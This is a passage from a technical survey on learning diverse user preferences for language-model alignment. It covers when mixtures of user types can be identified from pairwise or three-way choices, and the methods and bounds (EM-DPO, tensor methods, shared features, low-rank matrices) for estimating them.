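The condition on features is much stronger. Each feature must vary separately from the others, and the data must include slates of nearly identical responses. If the longer responses in a dataset are always the more formal ones, no amount of such data can distinguish a preference for length from a preference for formality. Text is discrete, so language-model features can satisfy the condition only approximately. The features must also be known in advance, and the reward must be linear in them. Chidambaram and colleagues leave more general rewards as an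 open question.

If users write their own prompts, the prompts are not independent of the users' preferences. For example, programmers ask about code and also have tastes in answers that are typical of programmers. A developer can restore independence by assigning prompts and responses to users at random.

The theorem also gives no rate, and the signal is weak when responses are similar. Suppose a user's reward for one response is equally likely to be h higher or h lower than for the other two. That response's share of choices then exceeds one third by about h²/27. Detecting the excess takes about 1,700 answers if h = 1 and nearly 13 million if h = 0.1, because the number needed grows as 1/h⁴.

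A developer who knows f must still infer each user's weights. Suppose the developer has learned that half the users have reward r and half have −r. The developer can then guess a new user's type correctly 79% of the time from a best-of-three choice, and 88% of the time from a comparison of A with C. The third option helps the developer discover which types exist, but a well-chosen pair is better for identifying a user's type.

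### A test with opposite personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues compared pairs with triples on simulated users. They used MPI, a dataset of 990 phrases, each scored −1, 0 or +1 for one of five personality traits. A phrase's reward is the weighted sum of its trait scores. Type 1 has the weights (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5), type 2 has the negatives of those weights, and type 3 has (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). Each simulated user chose once, from either two phrases or three. An algorithm then estimated the types and trained one language model per type. For each type, the table gives the accuracy of the model that suited it best.

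| Training method | Type 1 (30% of users) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Estimated types, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Estimated types, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

These results fit the theory. Types 1 and 2 cancel in pairwise data, where accuracy on them is close to chance, while type 3 has no opposite and can be detected from pairs alone. Adding a third option improves accuracy on types 1 and 2 but closes less than a third of the gap to the accuracy reached when types are known. Some of that gain may arise because a choice from three carries more information than a choice from two, but type 3 gained no accuracy, which counts against this being the whole explanation. Each phrase has a score on only one trait, so the features don't vary over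 an open set as the theorem requires. Triples can evidently help without that condition, at least when there are only three types.

### Fixed lists of responses

Much of the theory concerns a fixed list of items without features, such as the candidates in an election or several responses to one prompt. Such a list has finitely many slates and so finitely many choice probabilities, which can't determine an arbitrary distribution of rewards across users. The theorems therefore assume a small number k of user types, each with its own reward for every item. Identifiability here ignores how the types are labeled, since swapping labels doesn't change the data.

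Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, study the case in which everyone ranks the whole list. They prove that k types are not identifiable if the list has 2k − 1 items or fewer. For two types, that means three items. Their construction gives examples such as these two populations, whose users all give B and C a reward of 0:

| Population | Larger type | Smaller type |
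|---|---|---|
| X | 70% of users, reward 0.29 for A | 30% of users, reward 2.08 for A |
| Y | 80% of users, reward 1.10 for A | 20% of users, reward −0.69 for A |

In both populations, users rank A first 52.0% of the time, second 29.3% and last 18.7%, with B and C equally likely to fill either remaining place, so all six rankings have the same probabilities in X and Y. Yet everyone in X likes A best, while a fifth of the users in Y like it least. Even an unlimited number of rankings of these three responses can't show whether those users exist.

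The construction works because every type values all items except A equally, so only A's position in a ranking is informative. With 2k − 1 items, each type gives a list of 2k − 1 probabilities, one for each position A can take. Any 2k such lists are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero. Zhao and colleagues show that k of the weights are positive and k are negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two different populations of k types with the same distribution of rankings.

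A longer list doesn't help if each person ranks only three items at a time. Suppose everyone in X and Y also gives every additional response a reward of 0. Any three responses that include A then produce the same rankings as before, and any three without A produce all orders equally often. Pairs can't distinguish X from Y either, since A beats every other response 66.7% of the time in both populations. Zhao and Xia prove that, in general, orders over 2k − 1 items or fewer can't identify all populations of k types, however long the list is. With four types, people would have to rank at least eight responses at once, but psychologists advise a maximum of seven.

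For two types and a list of at least four items, Zhao and Xia prove that any one of these kinds of data is enough:

- orders over every set of four items;
- everyone's top three from the full list;
- everyone's top two from the full list, together with pairwise comparisons;
- choices from all slates of two, three and four items.

Four-item slates can distinguish population X from population Y, but the difference in choices is small. Given A and three other responses, users pick A 43.4% of the time in X and 42.9% in Y, so it takes about 77,000 such choices to tell which population is answering.

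Zhao and colleagues point to an earlier study that fitted four types of voter to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the types as voting blocs. Four types aren't identifiable from rankings of five candidates, so quite different blocs may fit the same votes equally well.

### How rare the exceptions are

Populations X and Y are unusual because every user in them is indifferent among the responses other than A. Generic identifiability allows for such exceptions. Zhang and colleagues' proof of generic identifiability from pairs requires at least five items. They also prove it for two types from choices out of three or full rankings, where four items are enough.

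The proof turns the choice probabilities into a system of polynomial equations. A result from algebraic geometry implies that, under mild conditions, the number of solutions is the same for almost all parameter values, so checking one suitable case is enough. For pairs, the case checked had five items, with e^reward equal to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for one type of user and 1, 8, 9, 3, 2 for the other, and 30% of users in the first type. Computer algebra found exactly two solutions, the true one and the same one with the types swapped. For longer lists, each additional item only adds linear equations.

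Zhao and colleagues prove that full rankings of m items generically identify k types if m is at least 6 and k is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This allows up to two types with six items, six with eight and 24 with ten. Zhang and colleagues leave the case of more than two types open for pairs and for choices out of three.

A population can also be close to an exception without being one. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) describes two populations that no comparison of three items can separate. In one, half the users rank four items a, b, c, d and half rank them b, a, d, c. In the other, half rank them b, a, c, d and half a, b, d, c. Whichever item we leave out, the remaining three appear in the same orders equally often in both populations. The populations differ only in whether the users who prefer a to b also prefer c to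 d, and checking this requires all four items.

The users in this example never make errors, which is the limit of the multinomial logit model as reward differences grow without bound. If neighbouring items in each ranking instead differ in reward by 1, users pick a from a slate of a, b and c 46.2% of the time in one population and 47.5% in the other. Telling the populations apart then takes about 12,000 answers. With differences of 3, the gap shrinks to 0.1 percentage points and it takes almost two million answers. Random errors help distinguish the populations because the chance of an error depends on the rewards of all the items on the slate.

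### Linked pairwise answers

Several pairwise answers from one person can replace a slate. Code each answer as +1 or −1, and let P_ka be the average answer of type a to pair k. If type a makes up a share q_a of the population, then the product of one person's answers to two different pairs k and m has the average

Σ_a q_a · P_ka · P_ma.

Oh and Shah build their method on such products. In the population with r and −r, suppose everyone compares A with B and A with C, and each answer is scored +1 if A wins and −1 if it loses. The average answers are 0.46 and 0.76 in one half and −0.46 and −0.76 in the other, so the product of a person's two answers averages 0.35 in both halves. If everyone were indifferent, it would average 0. This means that 68% of people choose A both times or neither time, compared with 50% under indifference.

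The same standard test needs only about 60 people to detect this, giving 120 answers, compared with 210 best-of-three choices. Asking one question twice took 170 people, and they might remember their first answer. With two different pairs they can't simply repeat it, although wanting to seem consistent could still affect the results.

Three-way choices are necessary only if each user answers once. Chidambaram and colleagues claim more broadly in their abstract that pairwise comparisons are insufficient with finite data per user and infinitely many users. But their proof covers only one comparison per user, and their counterexample fails when each user answers two linked comparisons. In the Taylor expansion, a single pairwise answer contributes only odd powers of β, but the product of two answers contributes even powers. Two linked comparisons per user are therefore enough to identify f under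 the theorem's other conditions.

Chidambaram and colleagues discuss the opposite extreme, in which one user makes enough comparisons for the learner to solve for that user's weights. This takes at least as many different comparisons as there are features, and the learner has to know the choice probability for each.

For a fixed list of pairs, products of two answers generally don't determine the types, so Oh and Shah also use products of three. Their guarantee requires the types' average answers to be linearly independent. This excludes a population with types r and −r, whose average answers are opposites, even though linked answers easily distinguish it from a population of indifferent users.

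Linked answers can also show whether differences between users last. Suppose everyone has the rewards r on half of all days and −r on the others. If each person answers once, the choices have the same distribution as in a population split evenly between two permanent camps, one with r and one with −r, whatever the size of the slate. The random-coefficients theorem would recover the same f in both cases. Personalisation based on past answers would work for the permanent camps but not when everyone's rewards change between days. If people answer the two questions on different days, the product averages 0.35 for the permanent camps and 0 for the changing rewards. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement so that it includes only the differences between permanent camps.

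Near-identical options in a slate are another source of false user types. The multinomial logit model handles such options badly, and a learner that assumes the model would attribute the resulting mismatch between choices from pairs and choices from slates to differences between users.

### Which result applies to which data

The results seem to conflict because they make different assumptions. "Strict" in the table means identifiable without exceptions.

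| Source | Distribution of users | Items | Data from each person | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chidambaram and colleagues | Arbitrary | Known, varying features | One pair | No |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, after Fox and colleagues | Arbitrary, subject to Carleman's condition | Known, varying features | One choice from three or more | Yes, strict |
| Zhao and Xia | Two types | Fixed list of any length | One pair or one order of three | Not strictly |
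| Zhao and Xia | Two types | Fixed list, at least 4 | One order of four, or one choice from a slate of 2, 3 or 4 | Yes, strict |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two types | Fixed list, at least 5 | One pair | Yes, generic |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two types | Fixed list, at least 4 | One choice from three | Yes, generic |
| Zhao and colleagues | k types | Fixed list of m | One full ranking | Not strictly if m ≤ 2k − 1; generic if m ≥ 6 and k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! |
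| Oh and Shah | k types with linearly independent average answers | Fixed list | Several linked pairs | Yes, under further conditions on the types and pairs |

Language-model data fit neither kind of theorem neatly, since every prompt has its own short list of responses. Two responses per prompt give only a single probability, and the results for fixed lists don't apply. If annotators rank four or more responses, those results can identify two types for each prompt separately, but a developer still has to match the types across prompts. If the types have shares of 70% and 30%, the shares are enough to match them. If the shares are equal, the developer needs either answers from the same person to several prompts or features that connect the prompts.

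## Estimating a small number of hidden types

Even when a population's types are identifiable, a developer still has to estimate which type each user belongs to and what reward each type has. Knowing every user's type would make it easy to fit one reward per type by maximum likelihood, and knowing the rewards would make it easy to check which one best explains a user's answers. Some methods compute the rewards from averages over the whole population, without assigning users to types. Others guess the assignment and then improve it. Below, k is the number of types, m is the number of responses on a fixed list, and n is the number of answers per user.

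### Assigning a user to a known type

Suppose the developer already knows the rewards of two equally common types. The types agree on most questions but have opposite preferences on a fraction f of them. On those questions the two responses differ in reward by 1, so one type picks the first response 73% of the time and the other picks it 27% of the time. A likelihood-ratio rule picks the type under which the user's answers are more probable. Answers to questions on which the types agree are equally probable under both, so they don't affect the choice. Each remaining answer favors one type by the same amount, so the rule picks the type that more of those answers favor.

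A single vote is wrong 27% of the time, and a majority of three is wrong 18% of the time. It takes 11 votes to bring the error below 5%. If the developer doesn't know in advance where the types differ and asks questions at random, most answers may be useless for this purpose:

| Share of questions on which the types differ | Answers per user for 5% error, reward difference 1 | Answers per user for 5% error, reward difference 2 |
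|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 | 3 |
| 50% | 24 | 8 |
| 20% | 61 | 20 |
| 10% | 122 | 42 |

The error falls exponentially with the number of answers. If p is the probability that a user gives their own type's preferred answer on a question that separates the types, the error is at most

½ · (1 − f · (1 − 2√(p(1 − p))))ⁿ.

With f = 20% and p = 73%, every 100 additional answers lower this limit about tenfold. A developer who must learn the rewards from the same data can't expect to do better than the figures in the table.

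### From products of answers to rewards

Oh and Shah never assign anyone to a type. In their model, each person compares n pairs, drawn at random from a set of pairs that the learner fixes in advance. If n is at least 3, averages of products of two and three answers are enough to work out the rewards:

1. For every two pairs, average the product of the two answers over the people who gave both. The resulting matrix M₂ estimates the sum over types a of q_a·P_a·P_aᵀ, where q_a is again the type's share and the vector P_a lists its average answers. The diagonal is missing, since it would take two independent answers from one person to the same pair. Because M₂ has rank k, the other entries determine the diagonal, and an alternating least-squares fit fills it in.
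2. Use M₂ to change coordinates so that the vectors √q_a·P_a become perpendicular and have length 1. M₂ alone can't reveal these vectors, because rotating them all together leaves it unchanged.
3. Average the products of three answers over the other half of the people. This gives a three-way array, or tensor, which in the new coordinates is a sum of k perpendicular components. Unlike the matrix, the tensor has only one such decomposition. Its components give the shares q_a and, after undoing the change of coordinates, each type's P_a.
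4. For each type, convert P_a into rewards with RankCentrality, an earlier ranking method. It sets up a random walk over the responses that moves from one response to another more often if the type tends to prefer the second. The share of time that the walk spends on a response is proportional to e raised to its reward.

For Ana's type, the walk would spend 67% of its time on A, 24% on B and 9% on C, and the logarithms of these shares are her rewards up to a constant.

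The guarantee requires more than linear independence of the P_a. The compared pairs must connect all the responses well, the difference between types must not be concentrated in a few pairs, and the types must be far enough apart. Oh and Shah give a simple sufficient condition: the shares are similar, and the cosine of the angle between any two types' vectors is below 1/(2k). For two types with equally strong preferences that disagree on a fraction f of the pairs, the cosine is 1 − 2f, so the condition requires disagreement on more than 37.5% of the pairs. Types that differ on a fifth of the questions fall well short of this, although the method may still work for them with more data.

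Under these conditions, the number of people needed is of order

k^3.5 · m³ · (log m)⁴,

provided that k is much smaller than m^(2/7). On a list of 1,000 responses, m^(2/7) is about 7. For two types and 100 responses, the sample-size formula comes to some 5 billion people before an unspecified constant. It is an upper bound from a proof and says more about how the cost grows than about how many people a real study would need.

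Oh and Shah also work out a case with two equally common types whose rewards are random and span at most 0.69. There, the number of people needed is inversely proportional to the number of answers each person gives, so the total number of answers stays the same. In the general bound, the number of people needed grows as e^(5R), where R is the largest difference between two rewards of one type. For Ana, whose rewards span 2, that factor is about 22,000.

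### Two types from one choice per person

Without linked answers, the learner has no products to average and has to rely on slates. Tang (2020), in *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, gives sample sizes for this case. If the two types are equally common, slates of two and three responses are enough. Tang builds on an algorithm by Chierichetti and colleagues to show that at most about 6m different slates are needed, with a number of choices per slate that grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed relative error in e raised to the reward. The types in populations X and Y have unequal shares, so this result doesn't contradict the fact that no data on three responses could separate those populations.

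For unequal shares, Tang's algorithm uses the m + 1 slates that contain all m responses or all but one, and it takes on the order of m³/ε² choices per slate. It takes this many because removing one response from a slate of m changes the choice probability of another by only about 1/m², and the learner has to measure that change accurately. With 20 responses and ε = 0.1, that is 800,000 choices for each of 21 slates, or about 17 million in total, ignoring an unspecified constant factor. Psychologists advise showing people at most seven options, which rules out such slates in practice.

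The algorithm also requires the learner to know the types' shares, and Tang sees no clear way to estimate them efficiently. It further assumes that two types are identifiable on some short list. Tang conjectures from numerical experiments that four responses are enough, and Zhao and Xia's theorem on slates of two, three and four already covers this. Tang leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can handle unequal shares with small slates.

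### Clustering users first

If each user gives many answers, the developer can try to sort users into types directly. Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, do this for users who each rank all m responses. They turn each ranking into a vector with one entry per pair of responses, 1 if the user ranks the first higher and 0 otherwise. A singular value decomposition keeps the few directions in which these vectors vary most, and k-means clustering then divides the users into k groups. Within each group, the share of users who rank one response above another estimates a Bradley–Terry probability. The log-odds of this share estimate the difference between the two responses' rewards, and a least-squares fit combines these differences into one reward per response.

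This first estimate is the starting point for expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with hidden variables. EM alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current rewards to compute the probability that each user belongs to each type. The M-step refits each type's rewards to all the rankings, weighting each ranking by the probability that its user belongs to that type.

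The theorem covers only the first estimate. It assumes k equally common types that differ on L of the m responses, with independent normally distributed rewards for these L and a reward of 0 for all the others. If U is the number of users, and U is large enough compared with k⁴ and km, the error is, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of m, at most of order

√(k²·m·log m / U) + √(km) / e^(L^0.99).

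The first term is ordinary estimation error, which shrinks as the number of users grows. The second comes from putting users in the wrong group, and adding users doesn't reduce it. It falls almost exponentially in L, so going from 5 differing responses to 10 makes it about 130 times smaller. L must exceed a threshold of order e^(C√(log m)), for some constant C, which grows faster than log m but more slowly than any power of m. If L grows at least as fast as some small power of m, the second term becomes negligible and clustering alone gives a good estimate.

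A full ranking gives the learner an answer on every pair, including every pair on which the types differ. With 20 pairwise answers per user, most entries of the vector would be missing and two users might have no pair in common, so the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary preference data. In their experiments with movie ratings, Nguyen and Zhang had to fill in missing ratings with a matrix-completion model before ranking up to 200 films for each user. Their largest tests therefore show that the algorithm is fast and fits well on rankings that users didn't give themselves.

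In simulations with 100 responses, 5 of which differed between types, starting EM from the clustering was consistently better than starting it at random. Some older versions of EM speed up the M-step by splitting rankings into pairs. From the same start, these were less accurate than the exact M-step once there were more than a few types. On the film data, with 100 films per ranking, the exact M-step fitted held-out rankings better than the pairwise version and took less than half the time.

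### Clustering reward models

In language-model data, the responses are new for every prompt, so a type can't be a list of rewards. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each type a vector of weights on d features that all users share. The algorithm first learns these features from everyone's answers. The data are labelled, with n comparisons per user. The algorithm then searches for k weight vectors, and an assignment of each user to exactly one of them, that together make the observed choices most probable. Finally, it trains one language model per type, which takes less computation than training one per user.

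A small k forces users with different tastes to share a reward, which biases it. A large k leaves fewer answers for each reward, which makes it noisier. Park and colleagues measure the difference between two sets of answers by a discrepancy: the largest gap, over all rewards the model allows, between the average log-probabilities that a reward gives to the two sets. If D is the average discrepancy between a user's answers and those of the user's whole group, the average regret is, leaving out smaller terms, at most of order

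κ · ( k·d·log(n/d)/n + D² )^(1/4), with κ = 2 + e^(2R) + e^(−2R),

where R now bounds the size of the rewards. The first term in the parentheses is the variance and grows with k, while D shrinks as the groups become more alike.

Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the algorithm puts Ana and Ben in one group. If they compare all pairs equally often, D is 0.41 and κ is 9.5, so the bias alone contributes about 6 to the bound, before any constant. No user can lose more than 2 units of reward in this setting, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss.

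The variance part of the bound is weak too. Because of the fourth root, halving it takes 16 times as many answers per user, whereas a bound of order √(d/n) would take four times as many. Since n is the number of answers per user, the leading term also doesn't fall when more users join, even though a group of a thousand like-minded users has more data than any one member. Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate mainly to the proof, which has to hold for every possible assignment of users to groups. The theorem therefore describes the trade-off in choosing k but doesn't show that clustering beats fitting each user separately on the same features.

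### One language model per type

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model because it uses the log-ratio between the language model's probability of a response and the reference policy's as the reward. Chidambaram and colleagues combine it with EM in a method called EM-DPO. It keeps k copies of a language model, one per type. In the E-step, the probability that a user belongs to type a is

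q_a · Π_j P_a(answer j) / Σ_b q_b · Π_j P_b(answer j),

where P_a(answer j) is the probability that copy a gives to the user's jth choice. In the M-step, each copy trains on everyone's answers, weighted by these probabilities, and the new share of each type is its average probability over users. The formula works for slates as well as pairs.

With two equally common types and reward differences of 1, one answer that favours type 1 raises that type's probability to 73%, and three such answers raise it to 95%. The product over j links a user's answers. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) also fits a mixture of DPO models by a form of EM, but it infers the type separately for each comparison. Its objective therefore treats labelled data as if they were anonymous, so two equally common types with opposite rewards would again look like indifference.

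Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on simulated users from four countries, using the answer frequencies in GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of international opinion polls. The training set had 1,500 users with 32 pairwise answers each. The table gives the accuracy for each country of the trained model that suited it best. The "Text clusters" method groups users by the average embedding of the texts they preferred and trains one DPO model per group.

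| Training method | Britain (15% of users) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Text clusters | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| True countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO gained about 3 points for Britain, the smallest group, and lost 1.7 for Indonesia. Averaged over the countries, it was less than half a point better than one model for everyone. Even knowing the true countries added only about one point, so no method could gain much on this dataset. EM-DPO gave larger reward differences between chosen and rejected answers than any other method, including training on the true countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest it may have found structure within countries, but a more confident model can also produce larger differences,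 and the accuracies show little sign of extra structure.

In the experiment on opposite personalities, each user gave only one answer. When users chose from three phrases, text clusters did 2 to 4 points worse than EM-DPO on each type. Both experiments match each group to the model that does best on that group's own evaluation data, so they don't measure how often the method assigns a new user to the right type.

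Chidambaram and colleagues propose a single model for cases where the developer can't tell a user's type. The model minimises the largest regret across types. Compared with ordinary DPO, it lowered the largest regret from 3.18 to 1.73 on the opinion data and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personality data. These regrets are calculated using the types and rewards that EM-DPO estimated, which can differ from the true ones. The personality results list four groups, although the simulation had only three types.

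### Wrong numbers, overlapping types and bad starts

All of these methods need k as an input. If k is too small, users with different preferences share a reward, as when Ana and Ben both get B. If k is too large, the tensor method can magnify noise, because its change of coordinates divides by the square root of M₂'s kth eigenvalue. With k = 3 but only two true types, the third eigenvalue is pure noise, and dividing by its square root magnifies the error. In clustering and EM, an extra type usually splits a real one or collects users with unusual answers.

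Nguyen and Zhang choose k with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises additional parameters. Chidambaram and colleagues compare values of k on validation data from each group, which a developer may be unable to collect without knowing the groups. They chose four types for both datasets, although the personality data had three. Accuracy showed no trend with k. Their other measure, the reward difference under the best-matching model, peaked at four or rose only slightly after that. A measure of this kind does little to prevent choosing too many types, because each additional model gives every group another chance of a good match.

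Overlap between types causes the largest errors when the method assigns each user entirely to one type. Suppose every question offers a short and a long response. Half the users prefer short ones by 1 unit of reward and half prefer long ones by 1 unit. If each user answers three questions and the developer groups them by majority, the users in each group give the majority answer 80% of the time instead of the 73% that a 1-unit preference implies, so the estimated reward difference is 1.4. If nobody has a preference, the same procedure still produces two groups that give their majority answer 75% of the time, an apparent difference of 1.1. Collecting more answers per user removes these errors, but adding more users does not. EM avoids them in large samples because it counts a user whose answers are ambiguous partly towards both types.

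EM never lowers the likelihood from one round to the next, but it can stop at a solution far from the best one. For example, if it starts with k identical copies of a language model and equal shares, every user belongs to every type with the same probability, all copies get the same training data, and the types never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by starting from a k-means clustering, and suggest demographic data or a language model's judgements as alternatives. But clustering users by the texts they preferred may group them partly by the subjects of the questions they happened to get. When the types are well separated, EM is guaranteed to reach them from a close enough start, but Nguyen and Zhang leave open how close the start must be for rankings.

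With large models, a wrong start can also reinforce itself. A copy trained on a user's answers gives those answers a high probability, so the next E-step assigns the user to that copy even more firmly. *BA-DPO* (2026), which uses EM-DPO as a baseline for another method, addresses this by splitting each user's answers into two halves. The copies train on one half and the E-step uses only the other, with the halves swapping roles every round. This removes the advantage of memorised answers, but leaves each E-step only half of a user's answers for working out their type.

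## Shared features with known users

With labelled data, Ana's own answers identify her whole reward if her comparisons cover the responses. For a fixed list of responses, this means her comparisons must connect them all. If her reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the feature differences between the responses she compares must span all d dimensions. With unlimited answers from each user, a developer could fit each user's reward separately, but this requires far more answers than most users will give.

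Sharing information between users reduces the number of answers each one has to give. Suppose all users judge responses by the same k features, with k much smaller than d, and differ only in the weight they put on each. The reward of user i for response y to prompt x is then

r_i(x, y) = w_i · ψ(x, y),

where ψ gives the k shared features and w_i the k user weights. Hidden types are a special case in which the features are the types' rewards and each user puts a weight of 1 on one feature and 0 on the others. In general, users can mix the features in any proportion. LoRe and PReF, two practical methods for language models, use this structure. Below, N is the number of users, n is the number of answers per user, and k counts features instead of types.

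If the developer knew ψ, the single-reward bound would apply to each user with k in place of d. With k = 8 instead of d = 4,096, bringing √(k/n) down to 0.1 takes 800 answers per user instead of 410,000. Shared features can also fill gaps in coverage. A user's other comparisons may reveal the weights that determine how much they would like a formula, even if they have never judged one. This inference depends on the assumption that the same features account for their preferences in both cases.

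### Different features, same rewards

In practice, the developer has to learn the features along with the weights, and the data can't determine either of them completely. Here are two ways to write the centred rewards of Ana (1, 0, −1) and Ben (−1, 1, 0) with two features:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Features of A | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Features of B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Features of C | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
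| Ana's weights | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Ben's weights | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Each user's reward for each response is the same in both versions, so the choice probabilities are also the same. In general, multiplying the features by any invertible k × k matrix M and the weights by the inverse of Mᵀ leaves w · ψ unchanged. If the users' weights span all k dimensions and the features vary in all of them, this is the only ambiguity besides the usual additive constants.

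The ambiguity doesn't affect which responses are chosen, but it matters to anyone who wants to interpret the weights. The cosine of the angle between Ana's and Ben's weights is 0 in the first version, which suggests unrelated tastes, and −0.71 in the second, which suggests opposing ones. A developer who clusters users by their weights, or names a feature "brevity", is relying on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Comparing the rewards that users give to the same responses is safer. The developer could also transform the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Only rotations and reflections then remain possible, which don't change angles or distances.

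### Learning features and weights together

Park and colleagues, whose clustering method reuses the features learned here, start from the d-dimensional feature vector φ of a pretrained language model. The shared features ψ can be any function of φ from a chosen class, such as multiplication by a k × d matrix or a neural network. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the function ψ and the weights w_1, …, w_N, each of length at most B, that together make everyone's answers most probable.
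2. Form a confidence set of all features and weights whose predicted reward differences stay close to the fitted ones on the pairs that each user compared.
3. For each user, choose the policy with the highest average reward, relative to the reference policy, under the least favourable member of the set.

The third step uses the same pessimism that Zhu and colleagues used for a single reward. The first step is harder than fitting a single linear reward because the model multiplies two unknowns, which makes the problem non-convex. The theorem assumes that the algorithm finds the best fit, but gradient descent may fail to find it.

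The guarantee rests on several assumptions. Realisability means that some ψ in the chosen class, with suitable weights, reproduces every user's true reward exactly. Diversity means that the users' weights together cover all k directions: the smallest eigenvalue of the average of w_i·w_iᵀ over users must be at least of order 1/k. Since the eigenvalues sum to at most B², the smallest can't exceed B²/k, so the weights must be spread almost as evenly as possible. If B = 1, k = 8 and only 10 of 1,000 users give one of the features any weight, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 0.01, compared with 0.125 for an even spread.

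A further assumption, uniqueness, is that if two feature functions give nearly the same rewards on average, they are nearly the same for every response, up to a rotation. Park and colleagues prove this for linear features, but the constant can be large. With d features, the squared error on an unusual response can be about d times the average. The assumption is doubtful for neural networks, since two networks can agree on typical responses and differ widely on rare ones.

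There must also be enough data for sample averages of feature products to be close to their true values for all candidate features at once. For linear features, this takes roughly d comparisons. The theorem gives no minimum for n, so it is unclear whether each user must supply that many. If so, most of the saving from sharing features would disappear.

Finally, the comparisons must cover the responses that the policy will choose. A coverage coefficient C_i measures how much larger user i's error can be on the best responses than on the compared pairs. If the best response to each prompt makes up 1% of the responses sampled for comparison, C_i is at most 10.

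### The upper and lower bounds

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of every user i is at most of order

C_i · κ · √( κ²·k·S/(N·n) + (k + log(N/δ))/n ),

leaving out a small regularisation term. As before, κ = 2 + e^(2R) + e^(−2R) if rewards lie between −R and R. S measures the size of the model class, and for linear features it is dk + Nk times a logarithm. The first term under the root is the error from learning the features and becomes smaller as more users join. The second is the error from learning one user's weights, and additional users don't reduce it.

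This second term is unavoidable, because even a developer who knows the features perfectly must learn k weights from n noisy answers. Park and colleagues show that when k is above 6 and each user gives enough answers, any method has regret of at least order Λ·√(k/n) on some problem, where Λ is the largest coverage coefficient allowed. Their proof adapts the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues for a single reward.

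For linear features, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √k once N is much larger than d. The first term then approaches k²/n, ignoring κ and logarithms, while the lower bound corresponds to k/n. The first term can't fall below order k²/n however simple the features are, because S includes k weights for each of the N users. This contradicts Park and colleagues' suggestion that the gap closes for simple enough feature classes. Closing it would take a sharper proof or a harder example for the lower bound.

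### What the parameter count measures

With N = 1,000 users, d = 4,096 and k = 8, separate linear rewards have Nd = 4,096,000 parameters. The shared model has dk = 32,768 parameters for the features and Nk = 8,000 for the weights. The total is 40,768, about 100 times fewer, and 64 of these are redundant because M can be chosen freely. With eight or fewer users, sharing doesn't reduce the number of free parameters, because each user can have their own feature and the model can then reproduce any set of linear rewards.

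The parameter count is a good guide to the average error, because a standard result for maximum likelihood bounds the squared error in the predicted choice probabilities, averaged over users, by a multiple of S/(Nn). The 40,768 parameters come to about 41 per user, compared with 4,096 for separate rewards, so the same bound requires about one-hundredth as many answers per user.

For any one user, the guarantee is weaker. The table leaves out κ, coverage, logarithms and other constants.

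| Setting | Squared error | Answers per user to bring its root to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | 4,096/n | 410,000 |
| Shared features, average over 1,000 users | 41/n | 4,100 |
| Shared features, bound for one of 1,000 users | 334/n | 33,400 |
| Shared features, bound for one of unlimited users | 72/n | 7,200 |
| Lower bound | 8/n | 800 |

The bound for one user improves on separate rewards 12-fold rather than 100-fold, because the proof multiplies the average error by k to cover the possibility that an error in a feature falls mostly on the few users who care about it. The 12-fold gain also ignores κ. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, κ² is 91, and it multiplies the feature-learning term a second time. With these numbers, the full bound is worse than the one for separate rewards, even with unlimited users. The extra factor may well come from the proof technique, but as it stands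 the theorem establishes how the error scales without proving that sharing helps at this size.

### Low-rank preference matrices

On a fixed list of items, the shared-features model needs no features from a language model. The centred rewards form a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each item, and the model holds exactly when this matrix has rank at most k. Statisticians already knew how to fill in a low-rank matrix from a sample of noisy entries, such as film ratings. Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, gave the first guarantee for doing so from pairwise comparisons.

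Their estimator minimises the preference loss plus a penalty on the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The penalty favours low rank but keeps the problem convex, so a bad starting point can't trap the algorithm. With N users, M items and T comparisons in total, the mean squared error over all users and items is at most of order

k·D·log D / T, where D = (N + M)/2,

times a factor that depends on the largest reward. If the matrix is only approximately of rank k, there is a further term that grows with the remaining singular values. With 1,000 users, 1,000 items and k = 8, a mean squared error of 0.01 takes about 5,500 comparisons per user before constants, compared with 100,000 if each user's reward is fitted separately. The order is the same as for numerical ratings, although a comparison reveals only which of two items the user prefers. In simulations with rank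 4 and matrices from 100 × 100 to 250 × 250, the errors for all sizes fell on nearly the same curve once Lu and Negahban divided the number of comparisons by k·D·log D.

The theorem has to exclude matrices in which a few entries are much larger than the rest. Suppose one user has a strong preference between two items and everyone else is indifferent to everything. The matrix then has rank 1, but no other row gives information about that preference, and a random sample of comparisons will probably miss it.

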